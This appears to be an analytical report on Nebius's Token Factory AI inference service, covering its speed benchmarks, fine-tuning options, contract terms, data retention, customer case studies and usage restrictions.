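Artificial Analysis compares the hosts of each model on a separate page. The table includes results from its April 2026 page, *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and from its pages for Kimi K2.5 (Non-reasoning), Kimi K3 (Low), MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The copies of the Nemotron page date from around October and early December. During the year, the firm changed its main measure from tokens per second to minutes per task in its own set of tests.

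| Date in 2026 | Model | Nebius | Place | Fastest other host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 391.9 tokens/s | 3rd of 15 | Fireworks, 410.3 |
| April | Kimi K2.5, no reasoning | 195.3 tokens/s | 4th of 8 | Eigen AI, 371.8 |
| Around October | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 365 tokens/s | 2nd of 5 | CoreWeave, 401 |
| Early November | Kimi K3, low effort | 3.4 min | 1st of 7 | Inco, 5.5 |
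| Early December | MiniMax M3 | 8.7 min | 2nd of 9 | CoreWeave, 6.9 |
| Early December | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 22.4 min | 5th of 8 | Baseten, 13.0 |
| Early December | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.8 min | 4th of 4 | CoreWeave, 2.9 |

The April result for Kimi K2.5 with reasoning supports Nebius's statement that models it had tuned with Eigen AI ranked among the fastest. Clarifai and Eigen AI came second and fourth, respectively, and only 5% separated first place from fourth. Within weeks, Nebius agreed to buy one of the two companies and license the other's technology.

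The later results don't show a general lead for Nebius. It was the fastest and cheapest host for Kimi K3 at low effort, but the slowest and most expensive for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For GLM 5.3, one of its main models, it took 16.0 minutes per task in late November, while Artificial Analysis lists Supernova at 5.6. Rankings also change with each host's load and software. An undated copy of Artificial Analysis's Kimi K3 page ranks Nebius fourth of six, at 13.0 minutes instead of 3.4. A customer who cares about speed should test the particular model more than once.

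Faster versions can also be less reliable. In late November, Nebius still sold a fast version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It finished a task in 6.0 minutes, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary version, and cost 38% more per task. But 26.7% of requests to the fast version failed because of errors, rate limits or timeouts, while none failed on the ordinary version.

### From a dataset to a deployed model

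To fine-tune a model, the shop might collect 5,000 past questions with good answers, set 500 aside for testing and upload both files. It then picks a model, a training method and a context length, which sets the longest example the training will accept. During supervised fine-tuning, the model reads each question and predicts the example answer one token at a time. The software measures how much probability the model gave to the correct tokens and adjusts the weights to raise it. Afterwards the shop tests the new model on the 500 held-back questions, since a model can memorise its training examples without getting better at new ones. If the results are good, the shop deploys the model. Nebius lists dedicated endpoints as the only deployment option, at least for tuned Llama models.

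Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It needs a lot of memory because the software must store several extra numbers for each weight. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per weight, or about 1.1 terabytes for Llama 3.3 70B, which is roughly the total memory of eight H200s.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (16.8 million), LoRA at rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 parameters to train, or 0.8% of the original number. Their product is also 4,096 by 4,096, so it can change any weight in the original, but each of its rows must be a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. That is often enough to teach a style, a format or a narrow task, but less often enough for a large new skill. SlimSpec also uses two thin matrices,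 but to replace a large matrix rather than add to it.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The shop could have a large model answer 50,000 old questions and fine-tune a small one on its answers. Draft models learn this way too, with the target model as teacher.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method needs no example answers and suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as writing code that can be checked with tests. Nebius sells it only as a limited professional service, and its documentation still lists it under "upcoming" options.

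### Which models can customers train?

In late November 2026, Nebius listed 47 models for fine-tuning.

| Family | Models | Range | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 33 | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3-Coder 480B | LoRA and full; full only for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 |
| Llama (Meta) | 9 | 1B to 70B, versions 3.1 to 3.3 | LoRA and full |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 3 | E2B to 31B | Full only |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 2 | 20B and 120B | LoRA and full |

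The context length for training ranges from 8,192 tokens, the default, to 131,072. That is ample for support tickets, but customers can't train on examples as long as the million-token inputs that many of the hosted models accept.

The list of models that customers can fine-tune is well behind the catalogue of hosted models. Of the models that Artificial Analysis tracked on Nebius in late November, customers could fine-tune only gpt-oss-120b and one version of Qwen3 30B. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scored 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The newest tunable Qwen was Qwen3.6 27B, although Nebius already hosted Qwen3.8 27B. The list had no Kimi, GLM, MiniMax or Nemotron models. DeepSeek V3 and V4 were on an October copy of the list, but not on the late November one. An older model may be good enough for a narrow job, and Chernin's argument for open models is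 based on such jobs. But customers can't start from the best open model with the standard service.

### What supports the claims about training?

Nebius has claimed that fine-tuning and distillation can cut cost and latency by "up to 70%". Artificial Analysis's measurements don't show whether this is true, because they cover the standard models, not those customers have trained. In its documentation, Nebius says only that fine-tuning "can lead to lower inference cost and latency".

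A saving of that size is plausible when a small model replaces a large one. At November prices, the shop's 10,000 questions would cost $40 on Kimi K3.1 Pro without caching and $10.50 on Qwen3.8 27B, which is 74% less before any training. The training is meant to make the cheaper model good enough. But these prices are for public endpoints, and a shop with little traffic could pay more for a tuned model on a dedicated endpoint.

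Nebius (2025) introduced Papyrax, a framework for training models across many machines. Engineers label each dimension of a model's matrices by its role, and a configuration file decides how to divide them among the GPUs, so the same code can run on eight GPUs or 1,024. Papyrax also reduces waiting by sending results between GPUs while they are still calculating. Nebius said, based on internal benchmark data, that it was 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than "open-source frameworks", and promised a comprehensive benchmark "in the coming weeks". The techniques are sound, but outsiders can't check the figure because Nebius didn't name the competing frameworks, models or hardware.

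The same announcement described work by Cosine, which makes an AI agent that writes software. Large banks wanted to use the agent but refused to send their code to closed models. Cosine trained Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b on Nebius's platform, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in which the model's code was run. Nebius wrote that the agent then matched OpenAI's o3 on software engineering tasks and went into use at one of Europe's largest financial institutions. It quoted Cosine in support but gave no benchmark or scores and did not name the institution. Even if the agent did match o3, that model dates from April 2025 and was no longer a frontier model by late 2026. Better material for an outside test is on Hugging Face, where Nebius has published two Qwen3 models that it trained itself for coding, along with about 67,000 recorded runs of coding agents.

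## What does it promise businesses, and what do its terms say?

When Nebius launched Token Factory in November 2025, it offered businesses dedicated endpoints with 99.9% uptime, controls over what each employee can do, security certifications, and inference that stores no copy of customer data. Much of this applies only to customers who choose the right settings or negotiate their own contract.

### Uptime and capacity

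Nebius advertised the 99.9% as a service level agreement (SLA), a contract term under which a provider usually owes compensation if it misses a target. That level allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. But customers who set up a dedicated endpoint themselves get no formal SLA unless their contract includes one, according to Nebius' *Capacity, availability, and service guarantees*. Nebius gives them only a historical average of about 99.9% of requests succeeding each month. That average doesn't bind the company, and it can hide an hour-long outage, which might affect few requests on a quiet night but could cut off thousands of buyers on the busiest shopping day.

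Nebius' general cloud *Service Level Agreement*, in force since 2 November 2026, applies only to services on a separate list. That list (Nebius, 2025), still unchanged in May 2026, includes virtual machines, storage and databases but not Token Factory. Even for listed services, Nebius compensates customers only with credit against future bills, which they must claim within 14 days.

The standard contract for Token Factory is Nebius' *Terms of Service*, whose 13 January 2026 version was still online in August. Under it, Nebius provides the service "as is" and does not promise that it will run without interruption or at any particular speed. Nebius' liability is limited to $500 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the claim, whichever is more, and it doesn't pay for lost profits. Nebius may delete a customer's fine-tuned model on three days' notice,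 although the customer owns it. These terms are common for a self-service product, but a company that would lose a lot of money in an outage needs a negotiated contract.

A "dedicated" endpoint also comes with weaker guarantees than its name suggests. If the online shop runs its assistant on two replicas and allows up to six before Christmas, Nebius guarantees only the two, and only while the endpoint is running. The other four depend on spare capacity. If a fault or maintenance stops the endpoint, all of its GPUs go back into a shared pool, and the shop must wait for new ones. Nebius warns that a restart can take much longer than the first deployment when GPUs are scarce. To keep its GPUs through such interruptions, the shop would have to reserve them through Nebius's sales team.

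### Certificates and access

Nebius consistently lists two security credentials: ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The third credential was ISO 27799, which concerns health information, in the launch release, but ISO 27701, which concerns privacy, in a guide to data handling that was online in November 2026. A hospital that relies on ISO 27799 should ask to see the certificate.

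The launch release also mentioned HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, as part of the SOC 2 report. A month later, a Nebius sales page still listed "SOC2 and HIPAA (in progress)", perhaps because nobody had updated it. Customers can get Nebius's audit reports through an online portal, some of them under a confidentiality agreement. They can also commission their own independent audit once a year, with 30 days' notice.

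The access controls work only if the customer maintains them. The terms require the customer to keep its list of authorised users up to date and make it responsible for anything done through its API keys, including by a former employee whose key still works.

### What three customers got from it

Nebius's main customer cases come from its own publications, which quote the customers' staff in support.

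Prosus cut its costs by "up to 26x" compared with proprietary models, according to Nebius. Nebius repeated the claim on a product page, again without naming the proprietary model, the open model that replaced it or the task. A saving of that size is believable, since the shop's job that costs $40 on Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $1.60 on Qwen3 30B, a 25-fold difference. But Prosus might have got most of that saving by using another host.

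In the same release as Prosus's reported peak of 200 billion tokens a day, Nebius wrote that Token Factory delivered 99.9% uptime "even for workloads exceeding hundreds of millions of requests per minute". Prosus's peak averages about 139 million tokens a minute, which would be roughly 116,000 requests if they were as long as the shop's, at 1,200 tokens each. At that length, 200 million requests a minute would use 240 billion tokens a minute, more than Prosus used on its busiest day. Nebius may have written "requests" where it meant "tokens". As written, the claim has no published evidence behind it and far exceeds any volume a named customer has reported.

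Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier* says Revolut's support system handles up to 1.2 million tickets a month, or about 28 a minute. That number mainly reflects the size of Revolut's customer base. About 80% of chats end without a human agent, but Nebius doesn't report how satisfied those customers were or how many gave up.

Revolut also runs nine AI agents that look for financial crime. The agents started on closed models, and costs rose as Revolut used the agents for more checks. The team tried DeepSeek R1, which couldn't take in enough text at once, and then Kimi K2, whose quotas were unstable under load. It settled on Kimi K2.5, which cost about a third as much as the closed models, and moved it to dedicated endpoints for stability. Because of that move, Revolut also wasn't affected when public endpoints, including the one for Kimi K2.5, were withdrawn in June 2026.

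The case study doesn't name the closed models Revolut used, so outsiders can't check the saving. Its claim that the agents prevent "millions of fraudulent transactions per month" is also hard to reconcile with their workload of two million tasks, because nearly every task would have to stop at least one fraudulent transaction. The reported drop in how often people handle each money-laundering investigation, from up to six times to about once, is more believable.

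The third customer, Sword Health, makes Dawn, a chat service for mental wellbeing that works without a clinician. Nebius' *Building Dawn. AI-powered mental health wellbeing support* describes how Sword replaced a model of 30 billion parameters with one of more than 200 billion, while its slowest responses fell from over 20 seconds to under 12. The 12-second target applies to 99% of responses. Dawn shows an answer only when it is complete, so users wait the full response time before seeing any text.

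Nebius attributes much of the gain to a draft model it trained for Sword. The large model accepted the draft model's guesses more than half the time. If the draft model proposed four tokens at once and the large model accepted each with a probability of one half, each check would yield about 1.9 tokens on average. That could cut 20 seconds of generation to a little over 10, plus the time for drafting, so the result is plausible. Nebius doesn't name the large model, give its cost, or make clear whether the 20 seconds refers to the old model or to the new one before tuning. Sword says Dawn also got better, but the case study includes no scores from the test Sword built to measure how well an AI supports people over many conversations.

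### How much does Token Factory earn?

Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* and Yicai's report on the same results give total revenue for the group and its AI cloud, but no figure for Token Factory. According to Webull, management described inference as a source of huge demand for computing power on the previous quarter's earnings call, but some of that demand goes to the GPUs that Nebius rents out by the hour rather than to Token Factory.

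At its peak, Prosus used 200 billion tokens a day. At $0.30 per million tokens, the November input price of several models in the catalogue, that would bring in $60,000 a day. A full quarter at that rate would bring in about $5.5 million, or 0.6% of the AI cloud's $974 million. Prosus pays for GPU time instead of tokens, so its real bill could be quite different. Still, Token Factory would need many customers of this size to become a large part of the business.

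### What happens to prompts and answers?

Nebius advertised zero data retention at launch, but customers have to switch it on. By default, Nebius stores their prompts and the models' answers for speculative decoding, which uses draft models to speed up responses. It gives no fixed period for keeping them.

Nebius has published two incompatible accounts of what it does with this data. In the November 2026 guide, it wrote that using the data for speculative decoding "does not involve training any model", but in the terms, it wrote that it collects prompts and outputs "for the purpose of training smaller Models used exclusively for Speculative Decoding". Nebius' *Privacy Policy*, in a copy from May 2026, also gives training smaller models as the purpose. Nebius included the clause in the August 2025 edition of its *Terms of Service*, before the renaming, and kept it in the October edition, which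 applied at launch.

Nebius states in the guide that the terms prevail wherever the two differ. Unless the company has changed the terms since August, customers who leave the default setting on should assume that their data can train draft models. Perhaps the guide was meant to cover only the large models that customers choose from. But draft models are also models, so a company's lawyers could easily read the guide and approve something that the contract doesn't promise.

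Nebius owns the draft models it creates, and the terms don't restrict each one to the customer whose data trained it. The risk of one customer's text appearing in another's answers is small, since a draft model affects the speed of answers, not their content. The stored copies are a bigger concern because they could be stolen, and Nebius may have to hand over personal data to the authorities.

Nebius's documents are also inconsistent about who controls the data. European privacy law distinguishes a controller, which decides why to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on a controller's behalf. In the guide, Nebius calls itself a processor for everything customers send to its models. But its privacy policy, which covers data Nebius handles as a controller, includes prompts and outputs submitted through the web interface and used to train draft models. A customer with European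 users would want Nebius to clarify its role in writing.

Zero data retention settles most of these questions. When it is on, Nebius keeps no copy of the data after processing a request and doesn't train anything on it. The setting covers an organisation's entire account, so the shop couldn't turn it on for customers' complaints and leave it off for product descriptions. Nebius also warns that it may slow responses. A company that turns it on but wants a draft model trained on its own traffic would presumably have to supply the examples separately. It is unclear from Sword's case study whether Dawn's draft model was trained on real users' conversations.

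### Where does the data go?

On a public endpoint, Nebius can process a request in any region and change the region without notice. It recommends these endpoints for testing and noncritical work, and tells customers not to use them for production that needs a stable region. For a dedicated endpoint, the customer picks the region and Nebius commits to it in the data processing agreement, which is part of the standard terms. The table lists the guide's rules.

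| Use | Where processing takes place | Where Nebius stores the data |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint, default setting | Any region | Finland |
| Public endpoint, zero retention | Any region | Nowhere |
| Dedicated endpoint in the EU, default setting | The chosen region | The chosen region |
| Dedicated endpoint, zero retention | The chosen region | Nowhere |
| Fine-tuning, EU customer | EU | EU |
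| Fine-tuning, US customer | US | EU |

The launch release offered zero-retention inference "in EU or US datacenters" for customers with strict rules about where data may go. These customers now need a dedicated endpoint as well as the retention setting, because zero retention controls only storage. Without the endpoint, a prompt from Germany could still pass through a data centre in the United States.

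If a dedicated endpoint's region fails, Nebius doesn't move the traffic to another region, so a customer who needs both European processing and very high uptime may have to pay for a second endpoint elsewhere in Europe. Data can also be accessed from outside Europe even when the endpoint's region is fixed there. Nebius mentions support and maintenance access by group companies in the United States, Israel and Serbia, under standard European contract clauses for such transfers.

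### Which uses does Nebius forbid?

The terms ban illegal uses and any use for military purposes, surveillance or biometric processing. Customers may not resell the service or use it for "competitive analysis or benchmarking". OpenRouter resells Nebius's models, so at least some companies must have permission that the standard terms don't give.

The benchmarking clause is awkward because customers need to compare hosts. Nebius itself cites benchmarks that rank it highly. A rival that tests Token Factory to improve its own service clearly breaks the clause. A customer that tries the same model on three hosts before choosing one probably doesn't, if "competitive" applies to benchmarking as well as analysis, but the wording is ambiguous.

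Nebius also forbids customers from using Token Factory "as or in a high-risk AI system", as defined in the EU's AI Act. The category covers systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The ban applies to every customer on the standard terms, even an American company whose product isn't available in Europe.

Some of the uses Nebius advertises may conflict with this. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so Revolut's financial-crime agents probably comply. But they also monitor customers' transactions, which could count as "surveillance", a word the terms don't define. Revolut uses a separate model, PRAGMA, for credit risk among other things. It trained PRAGMA on Nebius's AI Cloud, but nothing indicates that the model runs on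 Token Factory. Other customers could misread Nebius's product page, which recommends AI agents to "support risk workflows" with human review. If a system assesses the risk that a borrower won't repay, human review doesn't by itself take it out of the high-risk category.

Health uses are harder to judge. Under the Act, medical software is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as European law often requires for software that guides diagnosis or treatment. Dawn may avoid this because Sword presents it as wellbeing support, but its classification would also depend on what Sword intends it to do. Nebius' *Build and deploy clinical AI agents with NVIDIA Nemotron* promotes Token Factory for clinical agents, including ones for decision support and modelling patient outcomes. A hospital could use Token Factory to draft appointment letters without trouble, but using it to recommend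 treatments could easily break the standard terms. A health company should get an exception, which Nebius can agree to in an individual order form, before it builds anything of this kind.

### Who is responsible for misuse?

Nebius puts most of the responsibility on the customer. Each open-weight model comes with its developer's licence, and the terms make those licences part of the customer's contract with Nebius. A customer who breaks Meta's rules for Llama therefore also breaks their agreement with Nebius. If anyone, including the model's developer, sues Nebius over what a customer did with the service, the customer must defend Nebius and cover its losses.

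Even when Nebius's own engineers modify a general-purpose model for a customer as a paid service, the terms make the customer the model's provider under the AI Act. The customer then takes on the provider's legal duties, such as documenting the model.

Nebius reserves the right to screen, remove or delete prompts and outputs at any time, for any reason and without notice. It may also suspend customers who violate the terms and ask customers for identity documents. Neither its terms nor its data guide describes a content filter or a system for detecting abuse. Nebius may still have one, but customers shouldn't count on it. Sword runs its own safety model, MindGuard, which checks each message for signs of distress before Dawn responds. Many open-weight models also refuse some harmful requests because their developers trained them to, though customers can weaken this by fine-tuning.

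Zero data retention makes misuse harder to investigate. Nebius could still scan a prompt while processing it, but it couldn't look up later what a suspected fraudster had asked for. It would still have account details, IP addresses and technical records, which can link an account to a time and place. An investigator who needed the prompts would have to rely on whatever the customer had kept.
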